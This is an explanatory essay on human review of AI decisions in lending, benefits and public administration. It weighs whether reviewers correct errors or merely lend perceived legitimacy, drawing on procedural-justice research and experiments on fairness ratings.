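# Human Oversight of AI Decisions: Conferring Legitimacy and Correcting Errors

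## What is a human reviewer of AI decisions supposed to do?

Human oversight of AI decisions is any arrangement in which a person monitors what an AI system decides or recommends and can intervene. Banks use AI systems to score loan applications, public agencies use them to assess benefit claims, and hospitals use them to read scans. The reviewer is the person who checks the system's output, and the decision subject is the person the decision is about. Lawmakers favor human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires it for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

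People want a human to review AI decisions for two reasons. They hope the reviewer will catch the system's mistakes, and they hope the people affected will accept a decision more readily if a human had a part in it. A reviewer may achieve both, only one, or neither.

Most formal definitions of oversight are only about reducing mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and judges its effectiveness by how much rarer and milder harms become. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers oversight "meaningful" only if human involvement improves the quality of the decisions (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). By that standard, a reviewer who reassures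 every applicant but never improves an outcome provides no meaningful oversight. Organisations still employ such reviewers, so it helps to define oversight neutrally and ask separately what the reviewer achieves.

### Approval, monitoring and complaints

Oversight arrangements differ most plainly in what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Under case-by-case approval, which Baum and Laux (2026) call a gate in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, no decision takes effect until the reviewer approves it. Under monitoring, which they call a switch, the system's decisions take effect unless the reviewer steps in. A bank using a gate would hold a refusal letter until a loan officer approved it, whereas a bank using a switch would send the letter at five o'clock unless the officer stopped it.

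A gate guarantees that a person acts in every case, but that action may be only a click, so a gate is not necessarily safer than a switch. Approving an output without examining it enough to notice an error is rubber-stamping, which Baum and Laux don't count as oversight. They reserve the term for the switch role, filled by someone with the preparation and capacity to step in. That is narrower than ordinary usage, in which an officer who reads each file before signing a refusal certainly oversees the system. But their main point still holds that someone who watches a stream of decisions and stops the bad ones may protect people better than someone who has to act on every one.

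In review after a complaint, the decision subject challenges a decision that has already taken effect, and a reviewer reconsiders it. The decision subject's ability to do this is called contestability. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes accessible and user-friendly appeal mechanisms among the features of good oversight. Decision subjects determine which cases are reviewed and can provide facts that the system never had, but those who don't complain get no review. Baum and Laux describe audits in which reviewers go through a system's logs daily or weekly and then adjust the system, which helps later applicants but doesn't change past decisions.

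None of these positions helps much if the reviewer cannot use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs the power to make a difference, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and what would avert it, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A reviewer lacks self-control in this sense if the monitoring job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that the workplace routinely ignores.

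### Nine roles for one person

Those four conditions assume that the reviewer is there to reduce risk. In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) ask the more basic question of why lawmakers want a "human in the loop", meaning an individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision. They list nine possible roles for that person, several of which are unrelated to improving decisions.

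A human reviewer's most obvious role is to correct the system's outputs. The reviewer can fix plain factual errors or adapt an output to circumstances the system did not consider. For example, a doctor may know that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse the blood transfusion that a risk estimate assumes. The reviewer can also counteract bias when an output fits the data but reflects a prejudice that society rejects.

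As an example of plain errors, Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and then take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit put the error rate for these accusations at 93 per cent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent of the accusations were still wrong. The lower rate suggests that reviewers helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Even with review, too many accusations were false for it to count as a working safeguard.

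In the justificatory role, the reviewer gives reasons for a decision. A prisoner denied parole, for example, can use those reasons to decide whether to accept or challenge the decision. Many AI systems cannot supply reasons that satisfy the people affected, and sometimes even their designers cannot explain an output. A reviewer who understands the basis for the system's output can explain it to those people. If the reviewer does not understand it, offering an explanation anyway may make the decision look more legitimate, but Crootof and colleagues regard such an explanation as little more than rationalisation after the fact.

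The dignitary role is based on the idea that letting a machine make a serious decision about a person treats that person as an object. In the strong version of the argument, a human's presence is enough to show respect, so a reviewer could fulfill the role while approving every mistake. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human has to do something useful, such as consider individual circumstances or give the person voice, meaning the opportunity to present their views or evidence to the decision-maker. This version ties dignity to the reviewer's other roles.

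In the remaining six roles, a reviewer can act as a backstop when the system breaks down (resilience), bear the liability or the blame (accountability), serve as proof that somebody did something (stand-in), slow the process down (friction), preserve a human job (warm body), or help users deal with the system (interface).

One person often fills several of these roles, but success in one doesn't imply success in another, because the roles require different powers. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result, while justifying a decision honestly requires only an understanding of how the system reached it. A reviewer with neither may be enough to absorb blame. A bank could therefore employ someone who explains every refusal clearly and truthfully, including the mistaken ones, but can't reverse any of them. It could also employ someone who corrects mistakes but never speaks to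 a customer. The roles can also conflict. As Crootof and colleagues point out, lawmakers may keep a human involved for the sake of dignity even though accuracy suffers, and professionals who want to protect their jobs can easily argue that they are protecting accuracy.

### Separate tests for legitimacy and correction

Giving reasons and showing respect both bear on legitimacy, which has two meanings. A decision-maker has perceived legitimacy when decision subjects or the public believe that it is entitled to decide and that people should accept the result. It has normative legitimacy when its decisions deserve acceptance, whatever people believe. Philosophers treat this distinction as basic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* begins with it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) applies it to automated decisions. Stone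 and Mittelstadt observe that someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is making a claim about the practice, not reporting what other people think of it.

People can see an institution as legitimate when it does not deserve to be seen that way. Enron and Volkswagen passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct came to light. Stone and Mittelstadt expect automated decisions to mislead people more than most decisions do, partly because computation looks objective and partly because people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day. Companies also tend to keep the workings of their systems secret, so even a sceptical public has little evidence to judge them by.

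Stone and Mittelstadt deny that a bank earns its customers' acceptance just by making few errors, because how well someone uses power is a separate matter from who may hold it. A person might invest a friend's money far better than the friend does, but that gives the person no right to take over the friend's finances. They allow that a bank's right to set loan terms may already rest on existing law, but an outside firm that builds the bank's scoring model gains a say over applicants that no comparable process has authorised. Some theorists disagree and hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends in a way that no feasible alternative could improve on. On that view, an error rate is direct evidence about legitimacy, but customers' beliefs about the error rate still don't determine whether the bank's power is legitimate.

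Each property therefore needs its own test. Researchers can test perceived legitimacy by asking people what they believe about the decision. Normative legitimacy depends on whether people are right to believe it, which a survey can't settle and which requires an argument about entitlement. Oversight is corrective if it leaves fewer wrong decisions than the AI system would have made alone.

The count of errors has to include the mistakes that reviewers add. An override is any decision by a reviewer that departs from the system's output, rightly or wrongly. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of correct ones. In an invented example, a bank's system decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer with a hit rate of 40 per cent fixes 40 mistakes and leaves 60. If the same reviewer has a false-override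 rate of 2 per cent, 18 of the 900 correct decisions become wrong, and the total is 78 mistakes, fewer than the system makes alone. With a false-override rate of 5 per cent, 45 correct decisions become wrong and the total is 105, so the bank would have done better without the reviewer, even though the reviewer caught 40 real errors.

Problems arise when people feel reassured by the presence of a human reviewer and conclude that errors are being corrected. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules give the public and policymakers a false sense of security, and that agencies can then adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm. His argument depends on the empirical claim that reviewers do not reliably prevent the harm. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, a play on "greenwashing", make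 an objection that does not depend on this claim. They object to advertising a human in the loop without evidence that the human has an effect, even if such evidence might turn up later.

### Being in the loop and appearing to be

A system may also be advertised as having a human reviewer who in fact has no influence. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) therefore classify decision systems by whether a human is in the loop and whether one appears to be, which gives four combinations. They count a human as in the loop if a machine does the initial sorting and the human has meaningful influence over particular cases.

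| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| **No human appears to be in the loop** | Faux automation | Full automation |

In manifest humanity, a person visibly decides with a machine's help, as when a doctor uses medical imaging to reach a diagnosis. In full automation, a machine decides, and everyone can see that it does. In both cases, the apparent level of human involvement matches the actual level.

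Skeuomorphic humanity is named after design features that survive only for show, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. Examples include a chatbot that passes for a person and a human clerk at a vehicle licensing office who listens to a complaint about the paperwork rules but has no authority to make an exception. Faux automation is the reverse, a service that appears automatic but relies on a hidden human. Users of Expensify, an app for expense claims, thought software was reading their receipts when paid workers were transcribing some of them.

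Both mismatches make decisions harder to challenge. People who face the powerless clerk spend their effort on someone who cannot help them, and Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that dealing with a human calms them without giving them any real recourse. Under faux automation, people blame the wrong decision-maker, as when social media users blame the algorithm for a human moderator's decision.

Still, a reviewer with full authority to override decisions is in the loop even if their overrides make those decisions worse. Applicants may also resent a reviewer they can see.

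### One refused loan under four arrangements

A made-up case shows how acceptance and correction combine. A self-employed electrician applies for a loan she could comfortably repay. The bank's AI system misreads her irregular income and recommends a refusal. On the same day, it recommends refusing a man who could not repay his loan.

**Accepted and corrective.** A loan officer calls the electrician, asks about her income and reads her bank statements. The officer spots the misreading and, having the authority to override the system, grants the loan. The man also gets a call explaining why the bank will not lend to him. He is disappointed but thinks the bank treated him properly.

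A review can lead someone to accept a decision without being able to correct it. Suppose the officer still speaks to the electrician by phone, is just as courteous, and writes her a personal letter afterwards, but the bank allows nobody in that post to reverse a refusal. The electrician goes without the loan. She doesn't complain, because she believes that someone with the power to help weighed her case, so the bank never learns of the mistake. Her acceptance is real but undeserved, because it rests on a false belief about what the officer could do.

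When review is **corrective only**, the bank sends refusals automatically, and an analyst in a back office checks them against bank statements. Two days after her refusal, the electrician receives a second message saying that her loan has gone through. She doesn't know why, and for all she can tell, the machine reversed its decision at random. The analyst also checked the man's file carefully and confirmed the refusal, but the man sees only a form letter and concludes that nobody looked.

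Human review may neither confer legitimacy nor correct errors. The bank still sends form letters, and a clerk approves hundreds of refusals without opening the files. The electrician is refused the loan and thinks the bank treated her badly, and she is right. She may still end up better off than after the courteous phone call, because her grievance gives her a reason to appeal. If the bank has an appeals process that can reverse decisions, she could still get the loan.

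## Why do people accept a decision more readily when they have been heard?

The electrician who got a courteous phone call accepted a wrong refusal because she thought the officer could have reversed it. Psychologists have found that a hearing can make a decision seem fairer even to people who know the hearing will not change the result. They study procedural justice, the fairness of the process behind a decision as distinct from the fairness of its outcome, and mostly measure it by asking people how fair a process seemed.

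Research on this question began in the 1970s with the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who separated two kinds of control a person in a dispute can have. Decision control is the ability to shape the outcome directly. Process control is the ability to influence what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, describes how common procedures divide the two. People who bargain with each other keep both, while people who go to a mediator give up some process control but can still turn down any settlement. In an idealised adversarial trial, the parties present their own cases and a judge rules, so they have only process control. They have neither when an inquisitor both gathers the evidence and rules on it.

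Thibaut and Walker described several procedures for settling disputes to American students, leaving out words such as "judge" and "lawyer" that would have identified them, and asked which was fairest. A strong majority chose the adversarial procedure. Later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, so familiarity probably doesn't explain it. People in Asian countries, however, tend to be split between the adversarial procedure and mediation.

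A loan applicant has no decision control, since the bank decides. A reviewer who takes the applicant's call gives them some process control, also called voice. The rise in perceived fairness that comes with voice is called the voice effect.

Some people will accept a slower process in order to be heard. In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending car-accident suits worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, where each side told its story at a short, informal hearing. MacCoun, who helped to evaluate the programme, reports that cases took longer to finish. Without arbitration, most would have been settled privately and few would have gone to trial. Arbitration was compulsory for suits that hadn't been settled, but the parties could still settle first, and the share that did so fell from 92 to 45 per cent. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the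 story as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

### Better odds or a sign of respect

Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation for the voice effect, in which people value voice because it may get them a better outcome. People who can't make the decision themselves want the next best thing, which is a chance to influence whoever does.

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a relational explanation in the late 1980s. Everyone depends on groups and the authorities that run them, and so risks neglect or exploitation. People therefore watch how an authority treats them for signs of whether it is neutral, whether they can trust it and whether it regards them as full members of the group. Listening politely to an applicant shows that the applicant counts, whatever the decision.

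If people value voice only for its results, it should not make them more willing to accept a decision when speaking cannot change anything. If they value it as a sign of standing, it should still have that effect, and the effect should be stronger among people who care about belonging to the group. *Group belongingness and procedural justice* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke, 2004) supports the prediction about belonging. It found that voice made more difference to people whose peers had just included them in a group than to people whose peers had excluded them. MacCoun describes a similar pattern in a survey of union members who had been in conflict with their supervisors. Members who thought the procedure fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decision, but this was not true of members who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society.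 By the same logic, a hearing from a public agency should mean more to a citizen than a hearing from a lender means to a customer, although neither study compared the two.

Lind and Kees van den Bos later proposed a reason why treatment matters so much. People subject to an authority often can't tell whether it is trustworthy or whether its decision is right, so they judge by how it treats them. In their experiments, voice mattered less to participants who already knew how trustworthy the authority was, or who knew what other people had received. A refused loan applicant usually knows neither and can't inspect the scoring model, so most of the available evidence is how the person on the phone treats them.

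### Voice after a final decision

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested the instrumental explanation directly. As MacCoun describes the experiment, they gave students a work task and randomly assigned them to one of three ways of setting the workload. The students then rated how fair the procedure was.

| Condition | What the experimenter did | Fairness rating |
|---|---|---|
| No voice | Set the workload without asking for opinions | Lowest |
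| Voice after the decision | Announced the workload, said it was final, invited comments, then repeated it | In between |
| Voice before the decision | Proposed a demanding workload, invited opinions, then lowered it | Highest |

The students who spoke after the decision rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke. The workload stayed the same for both groups, so the difference can't be explained by students having changed the decision.

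The still higher rating from students who spoke before the decision is harder to interpret, because they also saw the experimenter lower the workload after hearing them. Their rating may reflect the timing, their own influence or their relief at having less to do than he had first proposed. No group in the experiment spoke before the decision and then failed to change it, which is the position of most people who argue their case and are still refused. So the rating doesn't show how a bank's refused applicants would feel about an early hearing.

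However, MacCoun reports that both groups with voice felt they had more control than the group without it, even though the experimenter had told the middle group that nothing would change. Earlier correlational work by Earley and Lind had suggested that a sense of control does not explain the voice effect, but this result leaves an instrumental explanation open. Students in the middle group may have half believed that a good argument could still affect the decision. Later researchers found that people who get voice after a decision often do believe this, and Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, cite that finding as a reason to doubt that such experiments are conclusive.

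### Hopes of winning

Hildreth and colleagues simply asked people about their chances before the result was known. They had 129 students spend five minutes listing uses for a cardboard box, and promised $5 to the half with the most creative lists. Some students then wrote an argument for why their ideas deserved to win. The experimenter told the others that participants normally got this opportunity but that it would be skipped in this session, and had them write about their hometown instead.

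Thibaut and Walker were right that voice raises hopes. Students who argued their case were more confident of winning, although arguing could not raise everyone's chances because only half could win. They also rated the process as fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. But their higher hopes did not explain the higher ratings, because students who expected to win were hardly more likely than the rest to call the process fair.

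A second experiment, with 355 people, added questions about whether participants felt valued and respected, and a new group that wrote about their hometown without being told that anyone might get to argue. Fairness ratings averaged 6.58 among those given voice, 6.28 in the new group and 6.09 among those whom the experimenter openly denied voice. Feeling valued accounted for much of the gap between those given voice and those denied it, as the relational explanation predicts, but it did not account for the gap between those given voice and the new group. Some of the apparent benefit of voice may therefore reflect how much people mind being refused a hearing. If so, applicants may mind an automatic refusal less when they don't know that other customers got to speak to an officer.

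These effects are small: voice explained about 3 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings in each experiment. Once participants knew the result, winning or losing affected how they felt about the whole experience more than voice did. The evidence for the relational explanation is also limited, because people rated how valued they felt and how fair the process was in the same questionnaire. The two ratings were closely related, but people may have felt valued because they thought the process was fair, rather than the other way round.

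### Paying the person who listened

Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, in *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, looked at what people would pay, because giving a high fairness rating costs nothing. They put 264 participants into groups of three. Two members earned money by counting zeros on a screen, and one of them did three times as much of this work as the other, at a higher rate. The third received a fixed fee, and so had no stake in the outcome, and divided the joint earnings of 2,000 units between the two workers as fairly as possible.

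In some groups, the harder worker could first tell the decision-maker what division would be fair, either as a number alone or with a written message. The harder worker later received an unexpected 1,000 additional units and could give any part of them to the decision-maker. The worker had to name a gift for each possible division before learning which one the decision-maker had chosen, so the researchers could see how people would treat someone who had ignored them.

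Workers without voice gave 103 units on average, while those who could state a number gave 210. Those who could also write a message gave 181, which was not a statistically significant difference from 210. Voice increased gifts even when the harder worker received less than half of the money, but the increase was not statistically significant when that share was below a quarter.

The workers with voice felt that they had more influence, but they did not expect a larger share, so higher expectations can't explain their generosity. They also ended up with less money, about 1,880 units on average compared with 2,144 for workers without voice. Part of the difference was the money they gave away. The rest arose because the decision-makers awarded them less, without knowing that these workers had been more generous to them.

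In an unplanned analysis, the effect came almost entirely from women, whose gifts more than doubled while men's barely changed. Survey results are mixed on whether women generally care more about procedures, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

*The Value of Voice in an Experimental Labor Market* reports another experiment with money at stake, in which employers decided whether workers could name the wage they wanted before the employer set it. Workers who had a say put in more effort on average. Because the employers chose whether to ask, workers may have responded to the goodwill they saw in that choice. That would fit the relational explanation, but a compulsory hearing might then not have the same effect.

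### When a hearing backfires

People who are asked for their views and still get a bad outcome sometimes react worse than people who were never asked. The psychologist Robert Folger identified this frustration effect in the 1970s. It fits the instrumental explanation, because being asked leads people to expect a better outcome than they get.

The effect of being heard seems to depend on who is listening. Kleine and colleagues discuss experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Ong and colleagues (2012) found that players who could make a request to the proposer held out for more money, while players who could express their opinion only to the experimenter settled for less. An earlier study, however, found that requests made players less likely to reject an offer of a given size. Proposers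 also keep whatever the other player doesn't get, whereas the decision-makers in Kleine and colleagues' own experiment gained nothing by refusing. A loan officer is somewhere in between, because the officer draws a salary either way but the bank has a stake in the answer. An applicant who thinks the officer is protecting the bank may feel more like the players who addressed the proposer.

How people react to being heard can also depend on how confident the leader seems. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments in which people gave their views either before or after a decision, to a leader who seemed either confident or unsure. Being heard after the decision provoked more negative emotion and more desire to withdraw than being heard before it, but only when the leader seemed confident. Perhaps people expect more from a leader who seems able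 to act on their views.

Organisational researchers use the term pseudo voice for a manager's invitation to comment when the manager has no intention of considering the comments. The usual example is a suggestion box that nobody opens. The experimenter in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's study was more honest, because he said openly that the decision was final. A bank does the same if it tells applicants that its officer would like to hear their views but can't reverse a refusal, whereas letting them believe the officer can reverse it is pseudo voice. That belief may win the bank more acceptance while it lasts, but once applicants suspect the truth, they have a reason to resent the hearing and to say nothing next time.

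In *Distributive and Procedural Justice in the Workplace*, Folger (1987) argues that people resent an outcome most when they can imagine a better one and blame somebody's improper conduct for not getting it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues used an unjustified scoring procedure to deny people a reward. Participants were more resentful if they believed a proper procedure would have given them the reward than if they believed they would have lost anyway.

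Few people subject to an automated decision can know whether a different procedure would have given them a better outcome. The electrician might suspect that a careful reading of her bank statements would have got her the loan, but she has no second decision to compare with the first. On Folger's account, she would be angrier if she knew that it would have.

Folger also argues that people judge a procedure by the results they think it usually produces rather than by the result in their own case. This would explain why the verdict in Thibaut and Walker's simulated trials did not affect how fair participants thought the procedure was. It also implies that people would think less of a review process if they knew that it rarely corrected a mistake. But an applicant who sees only one decision can't tell how often the reviewer corrects mistakes.

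A fair process seems to matter less to people who are already sure of the right answer. MacCoun describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and a colleague in which participants judged a criminal verdict. A fair trial made the verdict seem fairer when guilt was uncertain, but participants who had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent considered a conviction unfair however good the trial had been. Another of Skitka's studies looked at rulings that threatened people's deep moral convictions. Those convictions predicted whether people would accept the rulings better than their views of the procedure did.

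This should limit what a hearing can do for someone who knows for certain that a decision is wrong, such as a man whom a computer wrongly identifies as a fraudster. MacCoun is unsure how strong this limit is. People in court presumably feel strongly about the right verdict in their own case, but those who lose also care about how the court treated them.

### How good is the causal evidence?

Experiments have repeatedly shown that being heard can make people feel more fairly treated. The evidence that fair treatment leads people to see an institution as legitimate, and therefore to accept its decisions, is weaker because it comes largely from surveys.

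Researchers disagree about whether people consider an institution legitimate because its procedures seem fair, or consider its procedures fair because they already see it as legitimate. James Gibson concluded the latter from American survey data from 1987. He found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived procedural fairness and perceived legitimacy, 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance of decisions, and a negligible 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and a colleague replied that if fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the correlation between fairness and acceptance should be the product of the other two, 0.42 × 0.15, or about 0.06, which is very close to what Gibson found. But the product would be the same if legitimacy came first and separately produced both perceived fairness and acceptance, so the correlations fit either theory. MacCoun thinks that later evidence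 favours Tyler and that the influence almost certainly runs in both directions.

What people say they accept may also differ from what they do. In a survey of Californians by Tyler and Yuen Huo, trust in the authorities and fair treatment predicted whether people accepted a decision much better than the fairness of the outcome did. The strength of association was 0.46 for trust, 0.32 for treatment and 0.09 for outcome. For whether people complied, the figures were only 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07. Tyler and Huo point out that people also obey because they fear punishment, so fairness accounts for less of their compliance.

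*An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed 45 samples and found that fair procedures matter more to people when the outcome is bad. A reviewer's courtesy should therefore have most effect in refusals and accusations, where an uncorrected mistake also hurts the person concerned. *Justice at the millennium* (2001), a meta-analysis of 183 studies of justice in organisations, found that people's ratings of processes and of outcomes overlap a good deal, but that each still adds something to overall perceptions of fairness. However, pooling survey correlations does not show what causes those perceptions.

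More recent experiments still find this effect. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), in *Experimental insight into the fair process effect and its boundary conditions*, asked 239 people to imagine themselves as defendants in a criminal hearing that was either fair or unfair. Those who imagined a fair hearing trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. The gain in trust was weaker and no longer statistically significant among people who blamed the outcome on external causes. Ansems and colleagues present this limit as a possibility, because they did not randomly assign what people blamed. Participants also only imagined being convicted, and real defendants may react differently.

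Culture also makes some difference. Voice has a stronger effect on people who dislike aloof or arrogant behaviour by the powerful, an attitude that MacCoun describes as more common in the United States and Germany than in China or Mexico. None of the experiments described here involved an AI system, and people may not view someone who checks a machine's output as they view a judge or a manager.

### The charge of false consciousness

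If a hearing can make people content with a decision it can't change, an authority can use hearings to keep people content with bad decisions. Critics of procedural justice research have raised this objection since the 1980s, often under the Marxist label of false consciousness, meaning that institutions keep people ignorant of how the institutions really treat them. MacCoun reviews the debate.

Ronald Cohen argued that because employers and employees have conflicting interests, an employer may grant limited participation to secure loyalty without giving up anything that matters. Craig Haney made a similar argument in "Let Them Eat Due Process", that a preoccupation with procedure in American law distracts the country from large and lasting inequalities. Dennis Fox accused the psychologists doing the research of losing interest in outcomes and of assuming that authorities ought to have more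 legitimacy, when some may deserve less.

MacCoun tells a story that shows how easily a hearing can win acceptance. At a settlement conference, the lawyers in an injury case agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that she might refuse because she wanted a court to hear her. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and had her speak from the witness stand. After giving her account, she accepted the settlement. Her acceptance doesn't show whether the terms were good. The judge did her a kindness if they were, but if they were poor, he led her to accept too little money.

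Researchers in the field have several replies, one of which is that they raised the danger themselves. Tyler and Kathleen McGraw argued in a 1986 article that people learn from their culture to attend to their opportunities to speak and to overlook how little control they have over decisions. Lind, Kanfer and Earley warned that the effect they had found could lead people to see a patently unfair procedure as fair. They expected the problem to be worse outside the laboratory, where a decision-maker can hide the fact that comments make no difference. Researchers who give this reply show that they were not naive about the danger, but they also concede the critics' main point.

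Tyler has also maintained that he describes why people defer to authorities without taking a position on whether they should. In the terms used for AI oversight, he studies perceived rather than normative legitimacy. That is a reasonable limit on his research, but an organisation that uses his findings to reduce complaints can't claim the same neutrality.

Another argument is that fair treatment is good in itself. Even under the best institutions, interests conflict and resources run short, so somebody has to lose. A process that lets losers keep their dignity and go on cooperating is worth having. This argument is persuasive when the decision was correct or when there was no correct answer. It is much weaker as a reason to soothe someone the bank refused by mistake, when the bank could have fixed the mistake.

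The evidence doesn't entirely fit the critics' view either. Among the union members, those with a strong minority identity and a weak American one were less swayed by fair procedure. If fair procedures mainly served to pacify disadvantaged groups, one might expect these members, as the most alienated from society, to be especially susceptible.

MacCoun proposes treating false consciousness as a factual question. Researchers can compare what people believe a procedure does with what it actually does, without deciding which outcomes are just. If loan applicants think their officer can reverse a refusal and the officer can't, they are mistaken, whether or not the bank's lending policy is just. He also wants researchers to study why authorities choose procedures that have no effect and how they describe those procedures to the public.

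What people want from a procedure is harder to establish, because they give different answers before and after the decision. Tyler, Huo and Lind found in 1999 that people choosing a procedure beforehand preferred the one most likely to get them a good outcome. Once they had the outcome, they judged the procedure by how well they had been treated. Tyler and his colleagues trust the later judgement, because people overestimate how self-interested they are until they have been through the process. MacCoun suspects that people may also be reconciling themselves to a result they can no longer change. By the standard people use beforehand, the electrician would have chosen the officer who could reverse her refusal over the one who could only treat her kindly.

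## Does a human reviewer make AI decisions seem fairer?

People usually think a decision is less fair when a machine makes it than when a person does. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this the human-AI fairness gap in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. They found it in two experiments where people rated rulings by human and AI judges. The cases included a refund for a damaged camera, bail before a trial and a sentence for manslaughter. According to the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023), the person in court lost each time.

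*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) lists several exceptions to the gap. Students in one survey thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly and with less bias than a committee would. In another experiment, black participants preferred traffic cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local police employed too few black officers. People may well prefer a machine when they distrust the humans it would replace.

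An organisation can try to make its AI decisions seem fairer by adding a human reviewer. To test whether this works, researchers ask people to read short scenarios (vignettes) that describe the same decision with or without a reviewer, and to rate how fair the process is. The readers usually haven't lost anything themselves, so their ratings are only a rough guide to how a refused applicant would feel.

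### Reviewers who watch the machine

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who would get a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker then saw their own result, pass or fail, which the researchers had picked at random. In some versions a person supervised every decision the algorithm made, but workers didn't rate those versions as significantly fairer.

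Whether workers passed or failed mattered much more. Those who passed thought the algorithm fairer, and this difference was larger than the effect of telling workers whether the algorithm made more mistakes about some demographic groups than others. Later researchers have mostly written their vignettes about someone other than the participant to keep this self-interest out of the ratings. That makes it easier to isolate the effect of a reviewer, but it also removes the personal outcome, which probably matters most to someone facing a real decision.

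For *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues told 267 people about Kim, who applies online for a bank loan and is refused a few hours later. Some read that the process was fully automated, and others that a bank employee oversees the decision when the system's confidence is low. Both groups rated the procedure on seven criteria, such as consistency and freedom from bias, and their average ratings were practically the same (p = 0.95). In a further analysis, the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one.

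In their written comments, however, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already had a reviewer. One reason the reviewer made no difference may be that the employee saw only applications the system was unsure about, so Kim's might never have been reviewed, even if the system was wrong. Participants also rated the process with a reviewer as slightly less consistent and slightly more prone to bias, and 39 of them wrote that an algorithm helps to remove human prejudice.

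The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Yurrita and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about half a standard deviation, and some effects that other researchers have found are much smaller.

### Reviewers who make the decision

Two years later, a team with several of the same members found a large effect. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used a scenario based on a system Amsterdam had proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. The team first interviewed 21 people who let out their own homes, then gave vignettes to 223 people online. In the automated version, the system assessed a reported property and its output triggered a warning letter to the owner. In the other version, the system only flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated its output and used their own judgement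 to decide whether to send the letter.

Participants rated the version with the civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. They also rated the decision-maker higher on ability, integrity (being honest and principled), and benevolence. They still didn't see the civil servant as kind, since benevolence averaged −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 in the version without the civil servant.

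Perceived ability and perceived integrity each statistically accounted for the whole difference in fairness, so people may have thought the process fairer because they thought a person would be better at the job and more principled. Benevolence did not predict fairness after controlling for the other two. However, participants answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's qualities before they rated fairness. Several of those questions were in effect about whether the decision-maker cared about people, which may have reminded readers of the automated version that no person was involved and so widened the difference.

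Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the experiments disagree because the human's role differed. In the loan and Mechanical Turk scenarios, a person supervised the machine's decisions, while in the rental scenario a person made the decision with the machine's advice. A person also evaluated an algorithm's output in an earlier experiment by Nagtegaal (2021), in which the decision subjects were public employees. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's summary, the employees thought human decisions were fairer than automated ones for complex tasks, but the reverse for simple ones. Their ratings of the combination of human and algorithm fell in between and did not differ significantly from those of a human alone. People may therefore not want a reviewer for simple tasks.

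### How much work does the reviewer have to do?

People who care about who decides might also care whether that person examines the case. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested this with 1,598 people in the United States. Each participant read about one of four arrangements and rated its fairness from 1 to 7 in three settings: a police force predicting where violent crime would occur, a school choosing its students, and an agency deciding where to settle refugees.

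A purely human process averaged 4.89 and a purely automated one 4.64. The highest rating, 5.20, went to a process in which an official saw the algorithm's prediction but always analysed the case as well. In the fourth process, the official had the final say but usually relied on the algorithm without analysing the case. It averaged 4.84, which was significantly higher than the purely automated process and not significantly different from the purely human one.

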